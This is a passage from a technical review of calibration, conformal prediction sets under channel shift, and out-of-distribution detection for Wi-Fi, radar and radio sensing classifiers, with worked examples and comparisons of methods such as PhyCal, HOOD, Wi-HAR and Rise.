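YOLO was correct on about 54% of the simulated pixels that it labelled and the researchers could score, so temperature scaling sharply lowered its confidence. On the photographs, it was correct on about 98.5% of such pixels, but temperature scaling lowered its average confidence from close to 1 to about 0.34.

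YOLO's original ECE of 0.035, however, covers only the pixels the model labelled, which made up 1.0% of the pixels in the photographs, down from 6.0% in the simulated images. A robot operator could therefore see an excellent calibration score for a model that had labelled almost none of the scene.

Argüello Ron and colleagues conclude that the right correction depends on the model's architecture and on how its scores are distributed. Their results support the role of score distribution better than that of architecture, since they compare only two models, which do different tasks. The BCPNN result is also a mild test of domain shift. Its ECE was 0.385 on simulated images, and the small rise to 0.403 was no longer statistically clear when the researchers allowed for the similarity of patches from the same image. That adjustment made the intervals about three times as wide. Even with intervals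 that wide, it would still be clear that the corrections helped BCPNN in this arena, but whether they would help in another is unknown.

### Calibrated confidence can still be useless for rejection

A classifier that is right 40% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.40 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't help decide which inputs to reject. Lehmann and colleagues make the same point about a model that ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies.

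Another classifier might also be right 40% of the time, but assign a confidence of 0.85 to 400 of 1,000 windows and 0.10 to the other 600. If it is right on 85% of the first group and 10% of the second, its ECE is also zero. A system that rejected the 600 low-confidence windows would be right on about 85% of those it kept.

The Brier score does reflect this difference. A simplified form, which compares only the confidence with whether the label was right, gives 0.24 for the classifier whose confidence is always 0.40 and about 0.11 for the other one.

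Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* that temperature scaling typically lowers confidence in right and wrong predictions alike. They instead predict a separate temperature for each input, so that some confidences can rise while others fall.

In the two-room example, rejecting the 400 less confident windows raises accuracy from 83% to 93% in the training room, but only from 38% to 40% in the new room. A temperature of 13 makes the confidences in the new room almost exactly right, but it doesn't change which windows are rejected, so rejection still raises accuracy by only two points.

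Lehmann and colleagues measured this effect by discarding the least confident 10% of predictions. As the simulated cloud and noise got heavier, the improvement in accuracy shrank to nothing, and for a few networks discarding those predictions made accuracy slightly worse. They suggest basing rejection on the network's internal features instead of its confidence, but didn't test whether that works better.

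## Prediction sets when the channel changes

A system that has low confidence in any single label can return several instead of rejecting the input. These labels form a prediction set, such as "sitting or lying down", which is meant to contain the true label at a chosen rate. Coverage is the share of sets that do contain it. A radio receiver can use a prediction set by running a demodulator for each candidate modulation.

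### From nine labelled frames to a prediction set

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing how long the lists need to be. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, which works with any trained classifier and a calibration set of labelled examples.

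Suppose a receiver distinguishes the modulations BPSK, QPSK and 16-QAM, which carry one, two and four bits per symbol. An engineer has nine labelled frames and wants 80% coverage, so the acceptable miss rate α is 0.2.

1. The engineer runs the classifier on each frame and computes a score of 1 − p(true class). A high score means that the classifier gave the true modulation a low probability.
2. The engineer sorts the n scores and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here that is position 10 × 0.8 = 8.
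3. For a new frame, the receiver computes 1 − p for every class and keeps each class whose score doesn't exceed the threshold.

If the sorted scores are 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85, the threshold is 0.60. The receiver then keeps every class with a probability of at least 0.40:

| BPSK | QPSK | 16-QAM | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 | QPSK |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | QPSK, 16-QAM |
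| 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Empty |

An empty set always misses the true class, so some versions keep at least one class.

The 80% guarantee comes from counting. Take the nine calibration scores and add the score of the new frame's true class. If all orderings of these ten scores are equally likely, the new one has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest. In that case it doesn't exceed the threshold, and the true class is in the set. In general, if no scores are tied:

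1 − α ≤ P(true class is in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

Exchangeability means that all orderings are equally likely. It holds if the calibration frames and the new frame are independent draws from the same conditions. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate. If its probabilities were random noise, the sets would be random lists of classes, but long enough to contain the true class 80% of the time.

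The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but an engineer has only one. With nine frames, there is about a one in five chance that the true coverage is below 70%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 calibration examples, which typically give 88% to 92% coverage at a 90% target. That calculation assumes independent examples, so 1,000 overlapping windows from one Wi-Fi recording would be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

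A small calibration set also can't support a very high coverage target. For 95% coverage with nine labelled frames, the threshold would be the tenth score, but there are only nine, so the method has to list every class. The same happens for 99% coverage with 64 labelled frames.

### A fall in SNR

Now suppose the transmitter moves away and the SNR falls. Noise makes QPSK and 16-QAM harder to tell apart, so the classifier often gives the true modulation less probability. In ten frames from the weaker link, that probability might be 0.90, 0.75, 0.62, 0.55, 0.45, 0.33, 0.25, 0.18, 0.10 and 0.05. Only five of these reach the old cutoff of 0.40, so coverage is 50% instead of 80%.

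A cutoff of 0.18 would restore 80% coverage, but the engineer can't find it this way without true labels from the weaker link. The failure can also be silent. If the classifier gives a wrong modulation a probability of 0.90, the receiver returns a set containing only that modulation, which looks very certain.

The best-known correction is weighted conformal prediction, from Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. It gives each calibration example x a weight:

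w(x) = how common x is in use / how common x is in the calibration data

If 50% of the calibration frames are weak but 90% of the frames in use are weak, each weak calibration frame gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each strong one gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The threshold is then a weighted quantile of the calibration scores, so the high scores of the weak frames count for more. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. Changing the mix of test conditions lowered coverage from 90.2% to 82.2%, and weighting brought it back to 90.8%. They knew the exact weights because they had created the change.

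Weighting relies on two assumptions. A given signal must be as likely to belong to each class as before, and the calibration data must include the kinds of signal that occur in use. The second is a serious problem after a large fall in SNR. If all the calibration frames came from a strong link, only a few will look even slightly like the new ones, and those few get nearly all the weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

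effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

In the example with weights of 1.8 and 0.2, 1,000 frames count as about 610. After a large fall in SNR, this effective number can be so small that the threshold depends on a few unusual frames.

### How PhyCal finds a threshold without new labels

PhyCal, the method by Zhang and colleagues, simulates the missing weak frames. It starts with a trained classifier, 1,024 labelled frames from the original link and two batches of 1,024 unlabelled frames from the new one. It leaves the classifier unchanged.

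PhyCal first estimates signal quality from the waveform alone, using the correlations between samples up to seven places apart. Its larger versions add a small network that predicts each sample from its neighbours. White noise can't be predicted this way, so the network's prediction error gives another estimate of the noise.

PhyCal then makes eight versions of each labelled frame: the original, five with different amounts of added noise, and two with a short echo, a frequency offset and some noise. Because the true modulation is known for every version, a small model can learn how signal quality affects where the classifier ranks the true class. For example, the true class might nearly always rank first on clean frames but often second or third on noisy ones.

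PhyCal then estimates which simulated conditions resemble the new link. It compares the quality measurements of the unlabelled frames with those of the eight versions and finds the mixture of versions that fits best. In a test with real radios, when the distance grew from 1 m to 6 m, the mixture was 85% original frames and 15% frames with echoes and frequency offsets. If the new link isn't noticeably noisier than the old one, PhyCal uses only the originals.

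To set the threshold, PhyCal estimates what share of true classes would score at or below each possible value t:

estimated share = share predicted for the new frames + average prediction error on the simulated mixture

Suppose the ranking model predicts that 93% of the true classes in the new frames score below some value. On the simulated frames, where the answer is known, its predictions are 3 points too high, so subtracting that error gives an estimate of 90%. PhyCal chooses the lowest threshold whose estimate reaches the target, with a small adjustment for the number of frames. With enough data, the estimate is accurate if either the ranking model is right about the new link or the simulated mixture matches that link.

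### From high to low SNR

The hardest SNR test used RML22, a simulated dataset with 11 modulations. The labelled frames had SNRs of 10 to 18 dB, and the test frames had −6 to 0 dB. These are results for a ResNet that had already adapted to the new link using unlabelled frames:

| Threshold method | Coverage at a 90% target | Average set size at a 99% target |
|---|---|---|
| Original link's threshold | 56.8% | 2.4 |
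| Weighted conformal prediction | 66.0% | 6.7 |
| ECP, which adjusts scores for uncertainty | 70.2% | 3.1 |
| QTC, which recalibrates on unlabelled frames | 95.0% | 11.0 |
| SFCP, which trusts predicted labels | 99.0% | 8.9 |
| PhyCal, full version | 89.9% | 5.3 |
| 1,024 labelled frames from the new link | 90.1% | 6.4 |

PhyCal's coverage came as close to the target as that of the method that had labels. At the 99% target, the original threshold, weighted conformal prediction and ECP gave short lists, but their coverage fell well below 99%, so the short lists are not an advantage.

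The rival methods failed in different ways. The effective sample size of weighted conformal prediction fell from 1,024 to below 40. *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ECP and found that its methods nearly matched ones that use labels on several large datasets. ECP relies on the classifier becoming less certain when it makes more mistakes, and on these noisy radio frames the classifier didn't become uncertain enough. QTC met the 99% target only by listing all 11 modulations for every frame, which gives the receiver no information.

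PhyCal's result held for other classifiers too. Zhang and colleagues tested three network designs, each with and without adaptation to the new link. The original threshold covered 40% to 57% of the low-SNR frames, while a lightweight version of PhyCal covered 89.3% to 90.0%. At a 99% target, PhyCal covered 98.7% to 99.2% and still ruled out more than a third of the modulations on average.

This is strong evidence that simulation can replace labels when the change is a known kind of degradation. But RML22 suits the method very well. PhyCal's best-fitting mixture for this test consisted entirely of frames with added noise, so its simulation included almost exactly the change the test made.

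The 56.8% coverage is partly due to the choice of score. Another common score adds up the class probabilities from the most likely class down to the true one. With this score, a threshold from the original link covered 82.4% of the same frames without any information about the new link.

On real radios moved from 1 m to 6 m, the gain from PhyCal depended heavily on the classifier. For the adapted ResNet, PhyCal raised coverage only from 85.8% to 89.6%, because the original threshold was already fairly close to the 90% target. For one network without adaptation, the original threshold missed the target by 37 points, and PhyCal reduced the error to 6 or 7 points.

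### Changes that the simulation leaves out

PhyCal did worse when the new link differed in a way that its eight versions don't include. One test used a real 2.4 GHz radio link with echoes arriving 100 and 200 microseconds late. When the channel changed between direct reception and these echoes, PhyCal's three leading variants covered 83.7% to 84.2% of frames, below the 90% target.

The echoes arrive 200 and 400 samples late, but PhyCal's quality measurements compare samples only a few places apart. The echoes also leave the SNR unchanged. PhyCal therefore treated the new frames as clean and kept the original frames for its calibration. Echoes in an ordinary room would have much shorter delays, since a wave delayed by 100 microseconds has travelled 30 km farther than the direct one. The radios were 3 m apart indoors, so the echoes were presumably part of the transmitted signal.

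Zhang and colleagues rank these variants first among the label-free methods on this dataset, but the ranking includes tests in which the channel stayed the same. When the channel changed, SFCP came closer to the target, with 88.6% coverage. But its coverage was 95.5% when the channel stayed the same, so its lists were longer than necessary in those tests.

PhyCal can also fail when the signal improves, because it can add noise to a clean frame but can't simulate the clean version of a noisy one. When the radios moved from 6 m to 1 m, coverage was between 77% and 82% for three of the six classifiers, although it stayed above 89% for the adapted ResNet.

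More simulated channels would help with particular failures, but no method without new labels can be valid for every possible change. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* proves this for coverage of each class by constructing two situations with identical unlabelled data. In a simplified radio version, suppose 20% of the new frames look unlike anything in the calibration data, and they could all be QPSK or all be 16-QAM. A method that lists only QPSK for them covers at most 80% of all frames if they are 16-QAM. To be safe in both situations, it has to list both modulations, and if any of the 11 modulations is possible, it has to list all 11.

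*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) proves a related limit for predictions of continuous quantities. Even if the relation between inputs and answers hasn't changed, a method can't produce useful sets with guaranteed coverage from a finite sample unless we know either how the inputs changed or how the answers depend on them. PhyCal avoids these limits by assuming that the new channel resembles its simulations or that its ranking model still works. Its guarantee is therefore approximate and depends on those assumptions.

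### Good overall coverage, weak groups

Labels from the new link restore overall coverage, but coverage still varies with SNR. In the RML22 test, the threshold based on 1,024 labelled low-SNR frames gave 90.1% coverage overall, but only 81.3% at −6 dB compared with 96.3% at 0 dB. Coverage was lowest for the noisiest frames because they had higher scores and the same threshold applied to every frame.

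The conformal guarantee allows much larger gaps. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. Sets that always contain the true answer for the larger group and never for the smaller one have 90% coverage. In the living room, suppose the man lies down 5% of the time. The sets could contain "lying down" for only half of that time, and 92% coverage of everything else would still bring the total to about 90%.

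An engineer can calculate a separate threshold for each group if each has enough labelled examples and the system can tell which group a new input belongs to. When the groups are classes, the system doesn't know a new input's group in advance, so it tests each candidate class against a threshold calculated from examples of that class. Equal coverage for every possible input is generally impossible without strong assumptions or prediction sets too large to be useful.

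The full version of PhyCal in the table adjusts for estimated signal quality. It cut the gap between SNR levels from 15.1 points to 2.6 without using the true SNRs, but its lists were longer. They averaged 2.33 modulations over four changes of channel, against 1.82 for the single threshold with labels. In the real radio test at 6 m, coverage of 16-QAM rose from 58.3% to 80.4%, which is still too low for a system that needs 90% for every modulation.

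A change in how often each class occurs can also reveal poorly covered classes. When Zhang and colleagues made simpler modulations most of the traffic, the single threshold with labels for one classifier covered only 40% of frames from the worst-covered class, while PhyCal covered about 81%.

New labels, if available, can also help find the inputs the classifier is likely to get wrong. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use part of a small labelled set to train a second model, which predicts whether the original classifier is right. They use the rest to calibrate the prediction sets, which can then be larger where the second model predicts errors. The guarantee of overall coverage remains, and in their tests coverage of the difficult inputs improved substantially. But the labels have to come from the new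 conditions, so someone would have to record what the man does in the rearranged room.

### Calibrating on several rooms

An engineer without labels from the new room could calibrate on several other rooms. The rooms might be exchangeable even though windows from different rooms aren't. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) proves a coverage guarantee for a new group when the groups are exchangeable. Here, that means the new room has to be like another random draw from the same population as the calibration rooms. A family's living room probably doesn't meet that condition if the calibration rooms are three university laboratories.

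The number of calibration rooms matters more than the number of windows. With three calibration rooms, a new room has a one in four chance of being the hardest of the four, however many windows the other three supplied. A method that assumes only that rooms are exchangeable needs at least nine calibration rooms to guarantee 90% coverage without including every class in the prediction set.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over rooms, so coverage could be 100% in nine rooms and zero in the tenth. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) therefore also considers coverage of a whole sample of observations from a new environment. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) deals with new groups that already have some observations, as when a family has labelled a few minutes of data.

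A 2022 Wi-Fi study combined conformal prediction with several training domains and reported gains in accuracy. Training on more varied rooms can improve a classifier, but accuracy gains are harder to interpret when the output is a set. If a set counts as correct whenever it contains the true class, its "accuracy" is coverage, which rises as the set gets larger. Suppose a system names the right person out of ten 60% of the time, and its sets of three people contain the right one 85% of the time. The system hasn't become 25 points better at recognising people, and its sets should be compared with the original classifier's three most likely people, which might also include the right one 85% of the time.

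Coverage therefore means little without the set size, and neither shows directly whether the sets are useful. *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* makes this point about radio systems and reverses the usual procedure. The operator limits the size or cost of the sets, and the method estimates how often they will miss the truth. A set containing "sitting" and "lying down" is correct in both cases but doesn't help the daughter decide whether to call an ambulance.

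### The dog isn't on the list

All these methods build their prediction sets from the classes the classifier already has. When the dog crosses the carpet, even the full set of twelve labels doesn't contain the right answer, so coverage for the dog is zero. If dogs cause 5% of the windows and the sets cover 90% of the rest, overall coverage is 85.5%. Calibration doesn't reveal this because the calibration set contains no dogs.

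The size of the set isn't a reliable warning either. The set can be empty even for the man, if the classifier divides its probability among several activities, so an empty set doesn't always mean "none of these". And if the classifier gives the dog a 95% probability of walking, the set contains only "walking".

Angelopoulos and Bates treat unfamiliar inputs as a separate problem, in which the system scores the input as a whole instead of scoring each class. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of familiar inputs' scores, with the same small correction as before, limits false rejections to 5% on average, as long as the familiar inputs remain exchangeable. The guarantee doesn't cover how many dogs the system will catch, which depends on how well the score separates dogs from people. PhyCal doesn't include such a test, and Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work. RISE, the gesture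 system tested with a robotic arm, does use conformal scores to reject predictions that are likely to be wrong.

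## Rejecting unfamiliar inputs and testing the rejection

The living-room system needs an out-of-distribution (OOD) score to reject the dog. This score rates how unfamiliar the window is as a whole, instead of comparing the twelve classes with one another.

Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult introduced OpenMax, an early rejection method for deep networks, in 2015. It compares an input's class scores with the average scores of training examples from each of the input's highest-scoring classes. If the input is farther from a class average than nearly all of that class's training examples, OpenMax lowers the score for that class and gives the difference to an extra class called "unknown". Most later methods leave the classifier's probabilities unchanged and calculate a separate OOD score.

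### Six scores

In these formulas, p is a class probability, sₖ is the score for class k before softmax, and z is the list of features the network computes just before its last layer. A higher result from any of the formulas means a less familiar input.

| OOD score | Formula | Unfamiliar inputs it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − highest p | Those that fit one class much better than the others |
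| Energy | −ln Σ exp(sₖ) | Those that give any class a high score |
| Nearest training features | Distance from z to the closest training example | Those with the same features as a training example |
| Mahalanobis distance | Lowest (z − μₖ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μₖ) over the classes | Those near a class average, or different only where features normally vary a lot |
| Reconstruction error | Average of (x − x̂)² | Those that the network can rebuild anyway |
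| Evidential uncertainty | K/S | Those with strong apparent evidence for a known class |

Softmax gives the class scores (2, 0, 0) and (−8, −10, −10) the same probabilities, but their energies are −2.2 and 7.8. However, energy doesn't show whether one class scores higher than the rest. The scores (8, 8, 8) are all equal, yet their energy of −9.1 makes the input look more familiar than either of the others.

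The nearest-feature score needs a stored copy of the training features. Many systems use the distance to the tenth or fiftieth closest example instead of the closest, so that one odd training window has less influence. Rare activities cause false rejections. If the training data contains only a few windows of the man lying on the floor, a new window of him there may be far from all of them.

Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. In the formula, μₖ is the average of the features for class k, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the features vary and move together. Suppose one feature typically varies by 1 unit and another by 10, independently. A window 3 units from the average on the first feature scores 9, while a window 10 units from the average on the second scores 1.

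Reconstruction error measures the difference between an input and the version rebuilt by an autoencoder, a network that compresses the input and then reconstructs it. Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach (2023), in *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar*, trained an autoencoder only on radar images of people walking. They cut each image into four patches, rebuilt each patch and averaged the squared errors. The network is expected to rebuild a fan or a toy car badly because it was not trained on images of them. But the training does not guarantee this, and an autoencoder that has learned general rules about radar images may rebuild the fan quite well.

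Evidential networks output an amount of evidence eₖ for each class instead of a score for softmax. With K classes:

S = Σ (eₖ + 1), probability of class k = (eₖ + 1)/S, uncertainty = K/S

Evidence of (7, 0, 0) gives the first of three classes a probability of 0.80 with an uncertainty of 0.30, while evidence of (79, 9, 9) gives it the same probability with an uncertainty of 0.03. The output can therefore show that a person is probably walking but that there is little evidence for it. However, the network calculates the evidence from learned features, so a dog that moves like the man can still produce a lot of it.

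### Grading a detector

AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher OOD score than a random familiar one. If four familiar windows score 1, 2, 3 and 6 and three unfamiliar ones score 4, 5 and 7, there are 12 pairs. The unfamiliar window scores higher in 10 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can do worse than chance. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested Mahalanobis distance as a detector on altered recordings of brain activity. This method beat other classifier-based scores when the researchers resampled the signal, shuffled its channels or changed the reference electrode. When they filtered out frequencies below 4 Hz, its AUROC was 0.32 in one case and 0.25 in another, so the altered recordings usually scored as more familiar than the originals.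 This may be because removing part of a signal can shrink its features and move them closer to a class average.

AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but a working system uses one. Researchers therefore also report FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. A "false positive" here is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts, but in other studies, including the one on Rise, it is a good prediction that the detector rejects.

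A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a poor FPR95. Suppose 90% of familiar windows score below every unfamiliar window, and the other 10% score above every one. The AUROC is 0.90. But to accept 95% of familiar windows, the threshold has to be higher than all the unfamiliar scores, so every unfamiliar window is accepted too and FPR95 is 100%. *MahaVar* (2026) reports an example from image recognition, in which Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.87 and an FPR95 of 98% on one set of unfamiliar images. On another set, FPR95 was only 64%, although the AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.86.

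Someone who acts on the labels may care more about how many of the accepted ones are wrong. To plot the error rate against the share of inputs accepted, an engineer sorts the inputs from most to least familiar and calculates the error rate among the most familiar 10%, 20% and so on. If a classifier mislabels 200 of 1,000 windows, the curve ends at 20% for any familiarity score, because the system accepts every window at that point. If the score ranks all 200 errors as least familiar, the error rate is zero when the system accepts 80% of the windows, but if the score is unrelated to the errors, the rate stays at about 20% however many windows the system rejects.

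### A new class, a new room or a wrong label

All these measures depend on which inputs the detector was supposed to reject. Four windows from the living room show three different answers:

| What happens | Label | Class | Conditions | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man walks past the moved sofa | Walk | Known | Changed | Yes |
| The man lies down near the moved sofa | Sit | Known | Changed | No |
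| The dog crosses the carpet | Walk | Unknown | Unchanged | No |
| The man stretches | Wave | Known | Unchanged | No |

A detector of unknown classes should reject only the dog. A detector of domain shift should reject both windows with the moved sofa, even the one with the right label. A detector of wrong labels should accept only the walk past the sofa.

The stretching man is a realistic case. Cotti and colleagues found that, under familiar conditions, their best classifier mainly confused stretching, waving and lying down. A misclassified window may closely resemble the training data, in which case a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reject it.

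HOOD, Wi-HAR and Rise each come closest to testing a different one of these targets, so their headline numbers aren't comparable.

### HOOD: moving objects without a person

HOOD, the radar detector by Kahya and colleagues, treats people as familiar and everything else that moves as unfamiliar. The researchers recorded four people in 28 rooms, using half the rooms for training and half for testing. The unfamiliar recordings contained objects such as fans, a toy car, a robot vacuum cleaner, swinging laundry and a flying paper bag, with nobody in view. Because the familiar test recordings also came from new rooms, the detector couldn't score well just by detecting a change of room.

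HOOD makes two radar images, one that emphasises large movements and one that emphasises small ones such as breathing. It adds up 200 consecutive frames, or ten seconds of data, so that faint movements accumulate. It then compresses both images and rebuilds each one twice, once with a decoder trained on standing people and once with one trained on sitting people. It adds up the reconstruction errors to get one total for standing and another for sitting, and reports "no presence" only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

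The training recordings always included a person, sometimes with a fan or another moving object nearby. The network therefore learns to rebuild scenes with both, which addresses the problem of a dog that hides the man. This training may also make an object on its own easier to rebuild, and therefore harder to reject.

The AUROC was 0.957 for standing people and 0.930 for people sitting or lying down, an average of 0.944. FPR95 was less impressive, at 24% and 34%. With thresholds that accept 95% of the frames with people in them, HOOD would accept at least a third of the object-only frames as people, because passing either threshold is enough. HOOD instead uses thresholds that accept 90% of each kind of person frame, which should let fewer objects through but miss more people. Missing a person is a serious error because HOOD gives the same output for a rejected scene as for an empty room.

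Scores from ordinary classifiers did much worse than HOOD on the same recordings. Kahya and colleagues trained three sizes of ResNet to distinguish standing people from sitting ones. The AUROC ranged from 0.19 to 0.63 for softmax probability, from 0.47 to 0.71 for energy, and from 0.38 to 0.83 for Mahalanobis distance. The comparison slightly favors HOOD, since a network can learn to tell standing from sitting without learning what distinguishes a person from a fan. Much of HOOD's result also comes from signal preparation. Without the step that adds up frames, its AUROC fell to 0.85 for standing people and 0.76 for sitting people.

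### Wi-HAR: a new receiver position, person, session or room

Wi-HAR is the Wi-Fi activity classifier by Cotti and colleagues, with an evidential output layer for detecting domain shift. If F is the share of training windows with the same label and a lower uncertainty, its OOD score is:

score = −ln(2 × the smaller of F and 1 − F)

A window with median uncertainty has F = 0.5 and scores 0. A window scores 3.9 if it is either more uncertain or less uncertain than 99% of the training windows. A small floor inside the logarithm keeps the score finite.

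All the training data came from one receiver, here called A. The researchers tested the system on eleven datasets with other conditions and compared each with 480 familiar windows. The average AUROC was 0.897, against 0.662 for a score based on softmax. These are the evidential results:

| What changed | Receiver A | Receiver B | Receiver C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the receiver | Training data | 0.970 | 0.978 |
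| Another person | 0.693 | 0.970 | 0.974 |
| Same person, a few hours later | 0.790 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Same person, in an office on another day | 0.905 | 0.672 | 0.972 |

The average overstates how well the detector detects new people and sessions. Every familiar window came from receiver A, so the results for receivers B and C include a change of receiver as well as any change of person, session or room. Changing only the receiver gave 0.970 or more. With receiver A, the only result for a new person is 0.693, and the only one for a later session is 0.790. The three datasets from receiver A average 0.80, compared with 0.93 for the other eight.

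Inputs that differed more from the training data weren't always easier to detect. Receiver B in the office differed in position, room and day, but had the lowest AUROC of all.

### When most windows are familiar

Wi-HAR had a detection rate of 82.5% and a false rejection rate of 5.2%. Their usefulness depends on how common shifted windows are.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 windows are shifted, perhaps because a visitor sometimes walks through the room. Wi-HAR rejects about 83 of them. It also rejects 5.2% of the 9,900 familiar windows, or about 515. Only about 14% of the 598 rejected windows are therefore shifted.

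| Share of windows that are shifted | Share of rejections that are shifted |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 50% | 94% |

The tests by Cotti and colleagues used equal numbers of familiar and shifted windows, as in the last row. In the living room, the classifier produces about 10,800 labels an hour, so a 5.2% false rejection rate means about 560 wrongly rejected windows an hour on an ordinary day. The daughter's app could wait for a long run of rejections before alerting her, but that would help less than it seems, because neighbouring windows overlap so much that false rejections will tend to come in runs too.

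Moving a sofa is different because it shifts every later window. All the rejections are then correct, but the system rejects more than four-fifths of its windows until someone retrains it or moves the sofa back.

Rejecting windows lowers the error rate among accepted labels only if the detector rejects a larger share of wrong labels than right ones. Suppose the classifier is still right 60% of the time after the move, and the detector rejects 82.5% of both right and wrong labels. Of every 1,000 windows, it rejects 495 with right labels and 330 with wrong ones. Of the 175 labels it accepts, 70 are wrong, so the error rate is still 40%. The detector could do better if wrong labels had more unusual uncertainty than right ones, but Cotti and colleagues didn't test this.

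### Rise: predictions that are likely to be wrong

Rise, by Zhai and colleagues, tries to find wrong labels directly. For a system with six gestures, it works like this:

1. The sensing model gives six class probabilities.
2. Rise calculates a conformal p-value for each gesture. This is the share of examples of that gesture, counting the new signal itself, that fit the gesture no better than the new signal does. If four of 99 calibration examples fit as badly or worse, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05.
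3. Rise joins the six probabilities and six p-values into a list of 12 numbers.
4. An anomaly detector checks the list against those of training examples with the predicted gesture. The detector is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples. Rise rejects the prediction if the list falls outside.

Zhai and colleagues tested Rise on 11 sensing methods that used Wi-Fi, radio tags, ultrasound, vibration or motion sensors. Besides the changes around the robotic arm, they put a glass of water on a vibration-sensing surface, had people tap with wet hands and moved phones to another pocket. On average, Rise caught 92.3% of misclassifications and rejected 1.8% of correct predictions. Of the predictions it rejected, 94.5% were misclassifications.

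Used alone, the class probabilities missed many errors, and the p-values rejected too many good predictions. How much the p-values add should depend on the model. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, Rise bases the p-values on distances between signals, which the class probabilities don't fully reflect. Its general-purpose version calculates them from the class probabilities, so if a dog and a man produced the same probabilities, they would also have the same p-values.

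Zhai and colleagues use "drifting" and "misclassified" almost interchangeably, which makes it harder to tell what Rise detected. The three percentages are consistent only if about a quarter of the test predictions belonged to the group Rise was meant to detect. Average accuracy fell by 22% from more than 93%, so about a quarter of the labels were wrong. This suggests that the reported rates refer to wrong labels, not to every signal from a changed setting.

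On that reading, Rise would accept about 76% of predictions, and the error rate would fall from 25% overall to about 2.5% among those accepted. This is the most useful result of the three systems for someone who relies on the labels. But if only 1% of predictions were wrong, as might happen in an unchanged home, about two-thirds of the predictions Rise rejected would be correct. The tests also included no unknown gestures or activities, so they don't show whether Rise would reject the dog.

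Rejected signals can also help with retraining. Zhai and colleagues added a few of them, with their true labels, to the training data. On average, 1.12 labelled signals restored a model to 95% of its original performance, 89% fewer than with randomly picked signals. A real home may need more, since many of these tests changed one thing at a time and some used the robotic arm.

### Checking a neural receiver

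The internal values of a neural receiver, a network that recovers transmitted bits from radio signals, can also be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Each layer contains many channels, which here means separate grids of internal values, not radio channels. Tuononen and colleagues put the values in each channel on a common scale, estimate their distribution, and compare it with the distributions from training signals. This channelwise score is the more detailed description that detected nearly all the signals with widely spread echoes.

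That result doesn't show that the method is better than simple averages, because it also rejected more of the familiar signals, and a stricter threshold on the averages would have rejected more of the unfamiliar ones too. A fair comparison would hold both to the same false rejection rate, or use AUROC, and include more than one kind of unfamiliar channel.

A neural receiver can also be checked against a conventional one. In *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?*, Elnashar (2026) compared the two in 16 simulated mobile-network situations. The neural receiver did better in three, tied in ten and did worse in one. In another, it produced no usable output, a failure that is easy to notice.

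In the remaining situation, the neural receiver failed silently. It had been trained on transmissions with one or two reference symbols per time slot, and the simulated phone sent three, which the mobile standard allows. The output had the right size and normal confidence, but many bits were wrong.

Elnashar ran both receivers at once and switched to the conventional one when they disagreed on more than 5% of the bits. In the silent failure, this brought performance to within 0.02 dB of the conventional receiver's. But when the phone moved fast, the conventional receiver often made the mistakes, so disagreement was a bad reason to switch. A different rule, based on which receiver was relatively more confident about the disputed bits, worked well at high speed. Combining the two rules didn't remove the trade-off.

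The comparison is meant to detect wrong bits, whether or not the signal looks unfamiliar. It adds less than 5% to the neural receiver's processing time, but it requires an independent method that works. No conventional algorithm recognises twelve activities from Wi-Fi as well as a trained network does under good conditions. Simpler checks exist for a few labels, such as a pressure mat on the man's chair.

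### The argument over benchmarks

Most of these scores come from image recognition, where researchers disagree about what the usual tests measure. In a typical benchmark, they train a classifier on one collection of images and use another as the unfamiliar inputs. The new images may show new classes, but may also differ in lighting, style or camera. A detector can then get a high AUROC by responding to the change of camera instead of the new classes.

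Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common detection scores measure the wrong thing, whatever images are used. Softmax and energy scores measure how unsure a classifier is about which known class to choose, while distance scores measure how unusual its features are. Neither directly measures whether the input came from outside the training distribution, and training a classifier does not require it to learn features that would reveal this.

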